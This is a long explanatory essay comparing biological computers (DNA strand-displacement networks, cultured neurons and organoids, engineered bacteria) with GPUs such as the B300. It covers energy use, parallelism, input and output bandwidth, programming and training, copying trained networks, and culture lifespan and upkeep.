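With DNA, one joule is enough for about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the Landauer limit would allow only 17 times as many. The supercomputers of 1994 performed at most 10⁹ operations per joule, so DNA was 20 billion times as efficient by this measure. A B300 server performs almost 8 × 10¹² operations per joule, which reduces DNA's advantage to a factor of 2.6 million.

That is still a very large factor, but joining two strands is not the same as multiplying two numbers. Adleman left open whether anyone could use such operations productively, though he thought it conceivable that molecules could soon compete with electronic computers on problems like his route puzzle. Neural networks suit DNA less well because representing each number takes many copies of a strand, so one multiplication requires a huge number of reactions.

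For example, a weight represented by DNA at a concentration of 10 nM in 100 microlitres of liquid consists of about 600 billion strands. Fischer and colleagues put the energy of a DNA operation between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ joules, far less than a B300 server uses for one multiplication. But if each strand reacts once at the low end of this range, a single multiplication with DNA takes 6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, about 460,000 times as much as on the server.

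DNA would use the same energy as the server if only about a million strands represented each number, and less energy with fewer strands. At the same concentration, that would require droplets smaller than a billionth of a litre. Random differences in how many molecules react would matter more in such small droplets, although a million strands should still be enough for the low precision that neural networks need.

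Reusing the circuit takes far more energy than the reactions themselves. Song and Qian's DNA networks recharge when someone heats the tube and lets it cool. Heating 100 microlitres of water from 25 °C to 95 °C, a common temperature for separating DNA strands, takes this much energy:

```
0.1 grams × 4.18 joules per gram and degree × 70 degrees ≈ 29 joules
```

This covers only the water, and a real heating block also has to warm the tube, the metal and the surrounding air. With 29 joules, a B300 server could perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Heating a one-microlitre droplet would take only 0.3 joules, but the server could still perform 2 trillion operations with that energy. A DNA network with 100 inputs and nine possible answers performs about 1,800 operations between resets.

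## Parallelism, speed and the passage of data in and out

A machine that uses very little energy can still be too slow to replace a GPU. DNA networks take minutes or hours to give an answer, and most neurons fire about once a second or less, while a GPU's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Biology's massive parallelism can make up for the slowness of its parts, as supporters of biological computing usually argue, but only if those parts do different work.

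### What "massively parallel" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system is parallel if many of its parts act at once, and DNA easily meets this standard. In *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks*, Cherry and Qian told sixes from sevens using 200 microlitres of liquid, which held about 24 trillion weight molecules. But these molecules represented only 40 weights, with an average of about 600 billion copies each.

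In a more demanding sense, parallelism means performing many different calculations at once. The 24 trillion molecules performed 40 multiplications, while a B300 performs several million operations on different numbers every clock cycle.

Users care mostly about throughput, the number of useful results per second.

| | Parts acting at once | Different calculations at once | Useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
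| DNA network for two digits | 24 trillion weight molecules | 40 multiplications | one answer in several hours |
| Neuron culture in the grid game | about 100,000 neurons | unknown | one move every 6 to 12 seconds |
| B300 | billions of transistors | several million operations | up to 25,000 tokens per second |

The figure for the B300 assumes peak speed, a model with 300 billion weights and many users at once.

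Running many copies of a DNA network side by side can increase throughput. Cherry and Qian worked with plates of 96 small wells, each able to hold its own network and image. But every extra well needs more DNA and preparation, just as every extra GPU costs more money. A GPU can use one set of weights for many users, while a DNA network mixes everything in its well, so each image needs a separate copy of the network.

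### Searching with a planet's worth of DNA

Adleman's route puzzle suits DNA much better, because different strands in his tube represented different routes. But the number of routes grows very quickly as points are added to the map. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that the same search on a map of 200 points would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

If two roads lead out of every point, each further step doubles the number of possible routes, so 200 steps give about 10⁶⁰ routes. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, which would be too few even if each atom could represent a whole route.

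Mac Dónaill (1996), in *On the Scalability of Molecular Computational Solutions to NP Problems*, worked out how little a larger tube helps. Suppose a tube can just solve a problem of size n₁, and each extra unit of size doubles the work. With 10ᵏ times as many molecules, the new limit n₂ is:

```
10ᵏ × 2ⁿ¹ = 2ⁿ²

n₂ − n₁ = k / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.3 × k
```

A trillion times as many molecules (k = 12) would therefore add only about 40 to the size of the problem. Mac Dónaill also considered a computer made of all the matter in the universe, about 10⁸⁰ particles, which would add about 270 compared with a single molecule.

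This is a worst-case analysis, and Mac Dónaill accepted that molecules might still beat electronic computers on some problems. He estimated that a scaled-up version of Adleman's experiment could perform 10²⁰ operations, which would have taken a typical workstation of the time about 100,000 years. That was a strong argument for DNA in 1996, but a B300 now performs 10²⁰ operations in just under two hours, although an operation on a chip is not the same as joining two strands.

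Hartmanis's argument does not apply to neural networks, because they do not try every possible answer. Doubling a layer's inputs and outputs quadruples the number of weights it needs, whereas a route search doubles in size with each added point. A DNA neural network is limited instead by the number of distinct strands that can work in the same tube.

### How many strands can share a tube

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need 1.5 million kinds of molecule. Half a million of these are annihilators, which pick a single winner. A layer that passes on all its values would not need annihilators, but it would still need the million kinds of weight molecule.

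Each weight molecule combines one stretch of letters for its input with another for its output. Because these stretches can be reused in different combinations, this design needs only about 4,000 separate stretches to make the million kinds of molecule that link 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs.

These stretches must differ enough that strands do not bind to the wrong partners. Gowri, Sheng and Yin (2024), in *Scalable design of orthogonal DNA barcode libraries*, calculate how many sequences are possible if no run of k letters may appear more than once in the whole set:

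```
N = mᵏ / (L − k + 1)
```

If each sequence is L letters long and there are m different letters, there are mᵏ possible runs of k letters, and each sequence uses up L − k + 1 of them.

Cherry and Qian used only A, C and T, because strands without G are less likely to fold on themselves. They also did not let two stretches share a run longer than 35% of their length. For stretches of 20 letters, that allows shared runs of seven letters but not eight, so k is 8 and the formula gives 6,561 / 13, or about 500 stretches, only an eighth of what the large layer needs. With 30 letters, the same rule would allow almost 8,900 stretches, which is enough, but longer strands are more expensive to make.

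Sequences are not the scarcest resource. Gowri and colleagues designed more than a million 25-letter sequences in under 20 seconds on a laptop, using all four letters and allowing sequences to share runs of up to 11 letters. They warn that their rule cannot guarantee that strands will bind only weakly to the wrong partners. Stricter checks leave fewer candidates. *Hybridization-encoded DNA tags with paper-based readout for anti-forgery raw material tracking* reports keeping 127 of 10,000 random sequences, though it expects that a longer search would find more.

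Concentration is a harder limit. The weights in the two-digit network averaged 5 nM. A million weights at that concentration, each a molecule of about 75 letters, would put roughly 120 grams of DNA into every litre, before counting the fuel strands. The liquid would be very thick, and the strands would constantly bump into the wrong partners. Diluting everything a hundredfold would bring this down to about one gram per litre, but the molecules would meet less often, and the reactions would take about a hundred times as long.

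A molecule's position, as well as its sequence, could determine which other molecules it interacts with. Fischer and colleagues describe DNA origami, in which a long strand folds into a tiny scaffold and the arrangement of molecules on it encodes the weights. Molecules on separate scaffolds could then share sequences, because they would rarely meet.

Designers could also divide a network among many tubes and use the same sequences in each. With 1,000 weights per tube, about the scale of the network that learned in 2025, a model with 300 billion weights would need 300 million tubes. At 200 microlitres each, the tubes would together hold 60,000 litres of liquid.

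Recent DNA networks have not grown much. In *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one with 64 inputs that distinguishes four patterns, whereas a 2018 network had 100 inputs and distinguished nine digits. They designed it to be flexible rather than large. Making the liquid more acidic switches on extra connections, so the same mixture can sort patterns into two broad groups or tell all four apart.

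### Reading the answer from a tube

A DNA network's outputs are molecules, which have to be identified. Cherry and Qian attached dyes of three colours to the outputs. Their nine-digit network had six outputs, so they ran every experiment twice, with dyes on three outputs each time. At three outputs per run, a layer with 1,000 outputs would need 334 runs.

*Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* lists time, manual work and the cost of equipment as problems with the usual ways of reading DNA. It recommends nanopores, tiny holes that detect single strands by the change in electric current as each strand passes through. Nanopores need no dyes and could tell far more than three outputs apart, but the network would still need time to finish its reactions.

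Putting all the layers in one tube would avoid most of this reading, because the output strands of one layer can serve as inputs to the next. But the layers would then share one liquid, which makes crowding worse. If the layers are in separate tubes, a person or a machine has to carry the results between them.

Getting data in is also slow, because each image requires a new mixture of strands. This step is unnecessary when the input already consists of molecules. Cherry told IEEE Spectrum that an electronic network must first have molecular information converted into computer-readable form, for example by sequencing a patient's DNA. Text, photographs and sound, by contrast, start as electronic data that would have to be converted into DNA.

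### Neurons behind a few electrodes

Neurons are much faster than DNA. Schottlender and colleagues describe spikes as millisecond-scale events, with neurons usually silent between them. A signal takes about another millisecond to cross a synapse. Thin nerve fibres carry spikes at roughly half a metre per second, so crossing two millimetres of a chip takes about four milliseconds. A response that passes through several neurons takes tens of milliseconds.

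The electrodes limit the flow of data in and out more than the neurons do. The 60-electrode chips in the grid experiment had about 1,700 neurons per electrode. In 2023, Ikuro Suzuki and colleagues described a much larger array, which has 236,880 electrodes and can record from 33,840 of them at once. If it held 200,000 neurons, there would be about six per recording channel.

Adding electrodes helps only where there are neurons to record. In the first stage of the grid experiment, Zhou and colleagues placed the input and output regions on opposite sides of the chip and found that uneven neuron coverage limited the results. They later moved the input to the centre.

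Organoids are harder to record from because they are balls, so a flat electrode array touches only the cells at the bottom. Soft meshes of electrodes can wrap around the tissue, and thin probes can reach inside it, but both sample only some of the cells. Microscopes can record many neurons at once if the neurons contain a protein that glows when the cell is active. The most common of these proteins respond to calcium and take tenths of a second to fade, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

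Sending information into the cells is even harder. Zhou and colleagues write that reading neural activity has advanced substantially, while encoding information for the cells "remains profoundly difficult". In their experiment, the culture received only one of three possible signals per move.

### Bits per second

A choice between three equally likely moves carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With feedback, each move in the grid game took 6 to 12 seconds, which limited the culture's output to between 0.13 and 0.26 bits per second. A trained culture might not need feedback. Without it, a move would take two to four seconds, and the limit would rise to between 0.4 and 0.8 bits per second.

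The useful output was lower because the culture made mistakes. In the final round, cultures with the best settings made the matching move 53% of the time. If the three signals are equally common and the mistakes are spread evenly, each move carries only 0.12 bits of information about the signal, and the rate falls to between 0.01 and 0.02 bits per second. At that rate, the culture needs roughly a minute or more to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question.

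A B300 reads 8 terabytes, or 64 trillion bits, from its memory every second, about 250 trillion times the culture's upper limit of 0.26 bits per second. This comparison exaggerates the culture's disadvantage because most of the GPU's memory traffic is weights, and the culture's equivalent, its connections, never has to pass through the electrodes.

A language model also outputs little data, since picking one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes only 17 bits. If a whole model could fit in one dish, the electrodes would hardly slow it down.

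The speed of the electrodes would matter if the model were spread over many dishes. A large model passes about 10,000 numbers from each layer to the next, or 40,000 bits at 4 bits per number. Since a spike lasts about a millisecond, an electrode can register at most about 1,000 yes-or-no signals per second, and 60 electrodes can register 60,000. Passing one layer's results to the next would take two thirds of a second. With a hundred layers in a hundred dishes, each token would take more than a minute.

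Suzuki's array could in theory do each handover in about a millisecond, assuming every electrode is active half the time. But a neuron that fires once a second on average can convey at most about 11 bits per second, even if the exact timing of each spike carries information. At that rate, 200,000 neurons would need at least 18 milliseconds for the same handover, and the array would have to distinguish each neuron from the others.

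### How long one word would take

A model with 300 billion weights needs 600 billion operations per token, and a word is usually one or two tokens, so one word takes about a trillion operations. The table shows how long one machine of each kind would take to do a trillion operations, ignoring the time to reset it.

| | Time for a trillion operations |
|---|---|
| B300, arithmetic alone at peak speed | 0.07 milliseconds |
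| B300 with one user, including reading the weights | 20 to 40 milliseconds |
| 200,000 neurons, if a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second | 0.5 seconds |
| 200,000 neurons, if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second | 8 minutes |
| Neuron culture, judged by the grid game | 1,000 to 2,000 years |
| DNA convolutional network with freezing and thawing | 17,000 years |
| DNA network for two digits, at eight hours per answer | 11 million years |
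| Bacteria with four inputs | 80 million years |

The three rows for neurons differ so much because nobody knows how to count a culture's operations. Two are based on the assumption that neurons in a dish work as well as neurons in a brain. The third, for the grid game, includes only work the culture has demonstrated. A DQN needs about 64 operations to choose a move, and the culture takes two to four seconds to make the same choice, so its speed is equivalent to 16 to 32 operations per second.

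Running many tubes of DNA at once would greatly shorten these times, but only up to a point, because each layer of a language model depends on the results of the layer before it. At 20 minutes per layer, a model with a hundred layers would take about 33 hours to produce one token, however many tubes were used.

### Fewer steps and real-time control

Supporters of biological computing can object that a brain may need far fewer steps than a language model to reach the same result, because it works differently. People recognise a familiar face within a few hundred milliseconds. If each neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond, the brain has time for fewer than a hundred consecutive steps.

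Slow parts can therefore produce fast results. But a large language model also passes each token through only about a hundred layers, so the number of consecutive steps is similar. A brain can work quickly despite slow steps because billions of neurons can take part in them, while a culture has only a few hundred thousand.

There is also no good evidence that a brain needs fewer total operations to produce language. A person speaks one word about every 0.3 seconds. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 300 trillion operations in that time, 300 times as many as the model. Even his low estimate gives three trillion. Much of this activity has nothing to do with speaking, so the number for language alone could be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

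The reply is stronger for robots, which have to react in time but gain little from being a thousand times faster than necessary. Neurons can in principle react fast enough, and in the Pong experiment they moved the paddle while the ball was in play.

The grid experiment is less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues tried moves as short as half a second, but the 12 best settings all used moves of two or four seconds, excluding feedback. A drone flying at ten metres per second would travel 20 or 40 metres before the culture produced a direction.

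This delay is not a general limit of neurons. A fruit fly can change course in a fraction of a second with a brain of about 140,000 neurons, fewer than a CL1 usually holds. The connections between its neurons evolved for flying, whereas neurons in a culture connect without a set layout.

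## Programming, training and copying a biological computer

Unplanned wiring would matter less if engineers could rewire a culture to suit a task. To fully program any neural network, they must be able to set each weight to a chosen value, change the weights by a known rule when the output is wrong, and read the weights out for use in another machine.

A GPU offers all three abilities. Its memory holds each weight as a number that software can overwrite, backpropagation calculates the changes, and copying the network means copying a file. On analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electric charge, even setting a weight involves reading it. Engineers write the weight, measure it and correct it until it is close enough. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot write a weight more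 accurately than they can read it.

| | Setting a weight | Changing weights by a known rule | Reading and copying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | exact | backpropagation | exact, as a file |
| Neuron culture | not possible | only through the cells' own biology | partial maps, which nobody can load into another culture |
| DNA circuit | by measuring out strands | on a computer in advance, or by adding up examples in the tube | as a recipe of sequences and amounts |
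| Engineered bacteria | by choosing among gene variants | on a computer in advance | the cells copy their own DNA |

### Why backpropagation fails in living tissue

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and for an early weight this depends on the weights that come after it. Suppose an input of 2 passes through two connections in a row, with weights of 0.5 and 3. The output is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If it should have been 2, the error is 1, and the slope for the first weight is:

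```
error × second weight × input = 1 × 3 × 2 = 6
```

Calculating this requires knowing the second weight. If that weight were negative, for example, raising the first would lower the output. In a large network, an early weight affects the output along many paths, and the calculation requires the weights on all of them.

Researchers are getting better at reading connections between neurons. *Network intracellular recording and synaptic connection mapping with a microhole electrode array* (2025) describes a chip with 4,096 channels that recorded signals from inside more than 2,000 neurons. From these recordings, the researchers mapped over 70,000 plausible connections and classified them as excitatory, inhibitory or electrical, with an error of about 5%. An earlier array found just over 300 connections, according to Jung and Ham, who call their own 2025 array a "copy platform". But a CL1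 holds about a hundred times as many neurons as the chip recorded, and a connection's type doesn't determine its exact strength. Engineers could load such a map into a silicon chip but have no way to load it into another dish of neurons.

Setting connections is much harder than reading them. The most direct method uses plasticity, the tendency of synapses to strengthen or weaken depending on when the neurons on either side fire. In *Combination of High-density Microelectrode Array and Patch Clamp Recordings*, Jäckel, Bakkum and colleagues (2017) controlled tens of individual neurons in a culture with microsecond timing and caused short- and long-term changes at several synapses. They needed a fine glass electrode in the receiving neuron to measure the effect. Even if this method could give one synapse a chosen strength, the same spikes would reach the neuron's other synapses and could change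 those too.

Engineers could try to avoid reading the weights by nudging each one slightly and checking whether the output improves. This takes one more measurement than there are weights, as *Physical policy gradient theorem for in situ stochastic-adjoint training* (2026) notes. A culture of 200,000 neurons with 35 connections per neuron, the average in the 2025 map, would have 7 million weights. At two seconds per measurement, one step of gradient descent on one example would take more than five months, and the connections would change in the meantime. The method would also require a way to nudge one synapse at a time.

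Brains may solve this problem by tailoring the teaching signal to individual neurons. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, explain that nearly all modern learning algorithms tailor the signal to individual units, which lets them work in large networks. They trained mice to control a device through two small, intermingled groups of neurons and looked for tailored signals in the neurons' branches (dendrites). But even if the cortex produces such signals, it uses pathways that a culture may not have.

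### Four substitutes for backpropagation

Zhou and colleagues use "training" only for algorithms that adjust an artificial network, and "learning" for changes that the cells make themselves. The feedback pulses in their grid experiment depend on learning. After a bad move, each stimulation electrode had the same one-in-three chance of delivering random pulses, so the pulses did not target the neurons responsible for the mistake.

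Feedback could also be chemical, and Zhou and colleagues list neurotransmitters as one possibility. In animals, dopamine can carry more information than whether an outcome was good or bad. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine signals in mice reflected the strategy each animal was using, and that changing the signals with light affected behaviour differently from a water reward. Nerve fibres in a mouse deliver dopamine to particular places at particular times, but adding it to the liquid in a dish would expose all the neurons at once, so it would have the same weakness as the pulses.

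A trained readout, as in reservoir computing, is fully programmable because it is software, but it gives engineers no control over what the tissue computes. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* uses such a readout and describes its experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of whether organoids learn.

Researchers can also search for good stimulation settings, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 1,296 combinations. This is a very limited kind of programming, because the settings determine how well a culture learns but not what it computes. Choosing one of 1,296 combinations also specifies only about 10 bits, whereas 300 billion 4-bit model weights contain 1.2 trillion.

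### Do good settings carry over?

Zhou and colleagues scored each combination of settings by its average across several cultures, because settings that worked on only one would be of little use. The second stage of their search also tested whether the settings transferred to a different type of culture. The first stage used cultures of mixed cortical and hippocampal neurons, while the second used only cortical neurons. About one in five of the 64 shortlisted combinations still led to consistent improvement.

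The 12 successful combinations all share the same minimum frequency, current strength and number of time steps per move, and they include every possible combination of three maximum frequencies, two pulse lengths and two time-step lengths (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). If they had succeeded by luck, they would probably be scattered across the 64. The pattern suggests that a range of similar settings works, unless the researchers chose the 12 as a block. Zhou and colleagues leave open how far the settings would transfer beyond their own cultures.

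However, only the teaching method carries over to a new culture. Even with the best settings, the culture performs near chance at first and has to learn the task from the beginning.

Engineers have a similar problem with electronic devices that vary from one copy to the next. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) tested whether a readout trained on several sets of devices would work on a set it had never seen. This readout did better than one moved directly from one set to another, but the benefit levelled off once training included enough representative sets. The same approach might help readouts transfer between cultures, although it would have to cope with neurons that change over time as well as differ between dishes.

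### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped popularize backpropagation, calls computation "mortal" if what a machine has learned is lost when its hardware fails. A digital model is immortal in this sense because its weights can outlast any particular chip.

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) gives a reason to accept mortality, meaning that what a machine learns is lost when its hardware dies. Different digital computers can run the same program only because their chips are built very precisely and run at high power, so that they all behave identically. Identical behavior was essential when people had to tell computers exactly what to do. A machine that learns could instead adapt to the quirks of its own hardware, which could then be cheap, irregular and very low in power, like a brain. It would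 need a learning algorithm that works without a good model of the hardware.

But Hinton finds the reasons against it stronger. A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies of one model can each train on different data and then average their weight changes. If one copy raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another lowers it to 0.48, both can continue with 0.51, which reflects both sets of data. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton considers such copies millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, and concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

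Averaging works because each weight has the same function in every copy. Two cultures have no matching synapses, so engineers could not average their connections even if they could read and set every one.

Mortality also comes in degrees. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to chips made of memristors. Each chip distorts the weights in its own way, so engineers have to train or at least fine-tune a network on the chip that will run it, and repeat this as the weights drift. But they can start from a nearly correct copy of the network, which they can't do with a new culture.

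### Training hardware of unknown behaviour

Hinton's learning algorithm for hardware without a good model is now an active area of research, mostly on electronics and optics. In equilibrium propagation, one of the main methods, the hardware itself carries the error signal. The engineers apply an input to a circuit of adjustable resistors and let it settle. Then they push the output slightly towards the right answer and let the circuit settle again. Each resistor compares the voltage across it in the two states:

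```
slope ≈ (nudged voltage² − free voltage²) / (2 × strength of the nudge)
```

If the voltage across a resistor rises from 0.50 to 0.52 volts, the slope is positive, so the resistor should conduct a little less. This rule can be applied without information from elsewhere in the circuit and without calculating a backward pass.

This works only if influence runs both ways through the hardware, so that a push at the output reaches the earlier parts. Abbott and Machta (2026), in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, describe a circuit that multiplies signals together, as the language models called transformers do. An ideal multiplier blocks the error signal completely, so they doubled the circuit and added components that pass the error backwards. In simulation, the circuit then learned to find an earlier match for the last character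 in a string and return what stood near it. Most synapses, like the multiplier, carry signals in only one direction, and nobody can add return paths to a living culture.

In *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a different rule, which trains one layer at a time, on a physical memristor chip. After loading the first layer onto the chip, they measured its noisy outputs and used them to train the next layer, which learned to compensate for the chip's flaws. On MNIST digits, the chip reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for weights trained in simulation and then transferred. When a component broke, accuracy fell to 73.5%, and retraining the later layers brought it back above 90%.

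Wang and colleagues also used light scattered by a disordered material, without measuring how the material scatters it. They left the material unchanged and trained only the digital layer that followed each pass of light. The system reached up to 86.4% accuracy on a standard set of clothing images with the full dataset. Cultures could in principle replace the scattering material, but their changing responses would cause the same problem as in reservoir computing. The method also still needs an ordinary computer to calculate the gradients for the digital layers.

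Other rules need no backward pass. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate slopes from forward runs alone and demonstrate the method on a simulated optical network. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) retrains one physical array alternately to recognise bears and birds. The researchers reset every memristor to the same starting state between tasks. A culture can't be reset this way, so traces of an old task could interfere with a new one.

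These methods remove the need to understand the hardware, but they still need parts that engineers can adjust, which in a neuron culture are the stimulation settings and the surrounding software. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) says that hardware that learns by itself is harder to design than hardware that only runs a trained network, and that electronic versions typically need an update rule at each connection. Synapses have their own local rules, but nobody has worked out how to use those rules to learn an arbitrary task.

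### DNA as a recipe

DNA circuits are much easier to program. Once a designer has converted the weights into concentrations, anyone can store the whole network in a file as a list of sequences and amounts. Weights set this way are therefore immortal in Hinton's sense, even if each tube works only once.

The strands are easy to copy. PCR, the copying method that Adleman used, can double the amount of DNA in each cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one strand into about a billion. PCR would be a poor way to copy a finished network, though, because it copies some sequences faster than others and the weights depend on exact amounts of each strand. A laboratory would instead make a large stock of each strand and mix them again by the same recipe.

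Even weights that a DNA network has learned in a test tube are, in principle, easy to copy. Dividing a well-mixed liquid leaves every concentration unchanged, so someone could train one large batch and pour it into many small tubes. Each tube could classify a different image, which would partly make up for the fact that each network works only once.

Changing the weights after the DNA is mixed is harder. Fischer and colleagues write that DNA is poorly suited to fast, repeated and fine adjustments, because its reactions are slow and the weights depend closely on which sequences are chosen. They also report that Sun and colleagues built a DNA network whose inputs can be washed out while the trained weights remain.

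### Backpropagation for molecules

*Backpropagation in Molecular Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to design DNA networks with the standard tools of machine learning. It uses short strands that bind to one another in pairs and come apart again, without strand displacement. Some strands are inputs, some are outputs, and the rest lie in between. The amount of each strand that remains unbound is:

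```
free amount of strand i = total amount of i / (1 + sum over partners j of K_ij × free amount of j)
```

K measures how strongly two strands bind. Suppose K is 1 litre per micromole and each strand is present at 1 micromole per litre. About 0.62 micromoles per litre of each then stays free. If an input doubles the amount of the second strand, the free amount of the first falls to 0.41. The network computes through many such shifts at once.

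The formula is ordinary mathematics, so the backpropagation in the title runs on a computer rather than in the molecules. It finds good values for the binding strengths and amounts, and a search program then looks for real DNA sequences with those binding strengths. All of this happened in simulation, including the tests of the finished networks.

The digit results show how hard it is to turn a mathematical network into molecules. A network in which strands could bind to many partners reached 92% accuracy on MNIST, but the researchers could not find strands shorter than 30 letters that would behave as the network required. When they limited the number of partners, accuracy dropped to 50% or less. A compromise, in which each intermediate strand responds only to a small patch of the image, reached 82%. The search program found 208 sequences for this design in about 20 minutes, and accuracy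 with their predicted binding strengths was 79%. That is well below the roughly 90% that a linear readout achieves, but far above the 47% that Cherry and Qian calculated for their nine-digit network.

The network also cannot have many layers, because an input's influence shrinks with every binding step and usually becomes negligible after four or five. The proposed solution is to extract the outputs, amplify them and pass them to another network, which would be slow and laborious. Each mixture works only once unless extra steps are taken to remove the inputs.

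### A general-purpose DNA computer

A GPU can run any program, whereas most DNA circuits do only one job. In 1994, Adleman imagined a general-purpose computer made of a single large molecule and enzymes that act on it. Hilbert, Gadzekpo and colleagues write in *Chromatin‐associated condensates as an inspiration for the system architecture of future DNA computers* (2025) that such a computer "remains to be achieved". They identify writing data as a weak point because cells read and copy DNA well but rarely write new sequences without a template, whereas electronic memory reads and writes about equally well.

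The closest working device is a DNA version of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can rearrange after it leaves the factory. Experiments with it show that one set of DNA parts can serve several purposes. Hilbert and colleagues propose a different design, based on how cells gather the machinery for reading genes into droplets that different genes visit in turn. A DNA computer could use such droplets as processors and bring stretches of stored DNA to them by address. So far they have built DNA structures that form droplets on chosen sequences. They leave logic, storage and algorithms to others, and they don't expect DNA computers to be faster than electronic ones except on extremely parallel problems.

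### Bacteria that copy themselves

Engineered bacteria copy their program whenever they divide. If a cell divides every half hour, one cell becomes a thousand in about five hours, and each carries the same genes. Li and colleagues set the weights by choosing among gene variants, so new cells inherit the weights with the DNA.

Ulmann and colleagues point out that genetically identical copies of a cell respond differently to the same input because of random variation inside them. Cells also evolve, and one that loses an artificial circuit may grow faster than its neighbours because it no longer uses resources to run the circuit. Ulmann and colleagues therefore see biological computing as a specialised tool for tasks in living systems, such as sensing chemicals or controlling a therapy.

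### One network, a thousand machines

A company that has trained a useful network usually wants to run it on many machines. Copying the 150-gigabyte language model from the earlier examples takes 12 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. If every machine that has the file sends it to another, the number of copies doubles every 12 seconds, reaching more than a thousand in two minutes. Software can check that every bit is correct.

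A fair comparison with cultures should use a network that can play the grid game. The small DQN has about 32 weights, which fit into 128 bytes, so sending it to a thousand machines takes a fraction of a second.

A trained culture cannot be copied. Mature neurons do not divide, and even if they did, their learning would be stored in their connections, not their genes. The company would have to thaw a thousand vials of young neurons, put them on a thousand chips and wait 60 days, as Zhou and colleagues did. It would then have to train each culture separately. Five rounds of 30 moves with rests take between 23 and 38 minutes, so training would take roughly 380 to 630 machine-hours in total, although the sessions could all run at once. The cultures would also play differently, and some might not learn at all.

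The 60-day wait applies only once per culture. Teaching a new task would take the company about another half hour on each machine, provided the old task did not interfere. A GPU operator could install the new version in two minutes, as before.

DNA falls between the two. At 200 microlitres per network, a thousand copies would need a fifth of a litre of liquid. A pipetting robot could spread this over 11 standard plates, and all the copies would have nearly the same weights.

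### Is exact programming necessary?

Supporters of neuron cultures can object that dogs and children learn without anyone setting their synapses. If living neurons learn from a few examples, each machine could learn its own task, and being unable to copy a trained culture would not matter. Learning on the spot also helps robots, because their bodies and surroundings vary and a copied program often needs adjusting anyway.

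A DQN can be trained once and copied, but each culture has to be trained separately, so the cultures' advantage shrinks as the number of machines grows. For a single robot playing the grid game, a culture needs five rounds of practice and the DQN needs 20 or more. For four robots, the cultures need 20 rounds in total, which is no advantage if the DQN also needs only 20. For a thousand robots, the cultures need 5,000 rounds. To break even at that scale, a culture would have to learn from a thousandth of the examples that the DQN needs.

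The comparison with dogs and children also leaves out the useful wiring that brains have from birth. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), who include Cortical Labs researchers, call this evolutionary "pre-training" in their review, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. They add that current technology cannot replicate the synaptic interactions of living networks.

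A language model running on silicon can also pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, because its earlier training gave it the general skill. Its operator pays for that training once and copies the result to every machine.

Exact programming also lets an operator correct mistakes. If a model on a GPU makes a dangerous error, the operator can retrain it, test the new version and install exact copies everywhere. With cultures, the operator would have to retrain and test each one, since success in one dish would not guarantee the same behaviour in the next. This may be acceptable for a single robot exploring an unfamiliar place, but it is a serious disadvantage for a service that has to give millions of users the same quality of answer.

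## Lifetime, upkeep and cost

Few neuron cultures last longer than several months, while a GPU can run for years. The cost of computing with neurons depends on how long the cells live, how much care they need and how much work they do in that time.

### From stem cell to disposal

A culture like those of Zhou and colleagues needs about three months before it can do anything, the last two of them on the chip. Cortical Labs then needs about a week to prepare its machines for each customer's job, because different jobs can call for different cells and surroundings, according to Landymore, in *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells…*

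Cortical Labs' product page for the CL1 lists a service life of "up to 6 months". If the company counts from the day the neurons go onto the chip, the neurons can work for only about four of those months. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive, told Information Age that the company has kept cells alive for 500 days "with no issues". That may well be true of its best cultures, but Chong did not say whether cells that old could still learn a task.

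FinalSpark's organoids have a similar lifespan. They can survive for years in a gently shaken dish but die much sooner on electrodes. In a newsletter, FinalSpark (2025) announced a record of seven months on electrodes, up from three. The typical lifespan is shorter, and *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, which came out ten months later, still gives about 100 days under favourable conditions.

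The cells need constant feeding because they use up the oxygen and glucose in the liquid around them. At Cortical Labs, an employee replaces the liquid every day, and the company adds nitrogen and carbon dioxide to the air to lower its oxygen to 5%, about a quarter of the normal level. Chong hopes to automate this work but thinks users will tolerate the manual routine for now, according to *Melbourne biotech launches cloud service powered by living neurons* (2026). The CL1 has a pump that can change the liquid automatically, but Zhou and colleagues used it for only nine of their 26 cultures. Staff fed the other 17 by hand every day.

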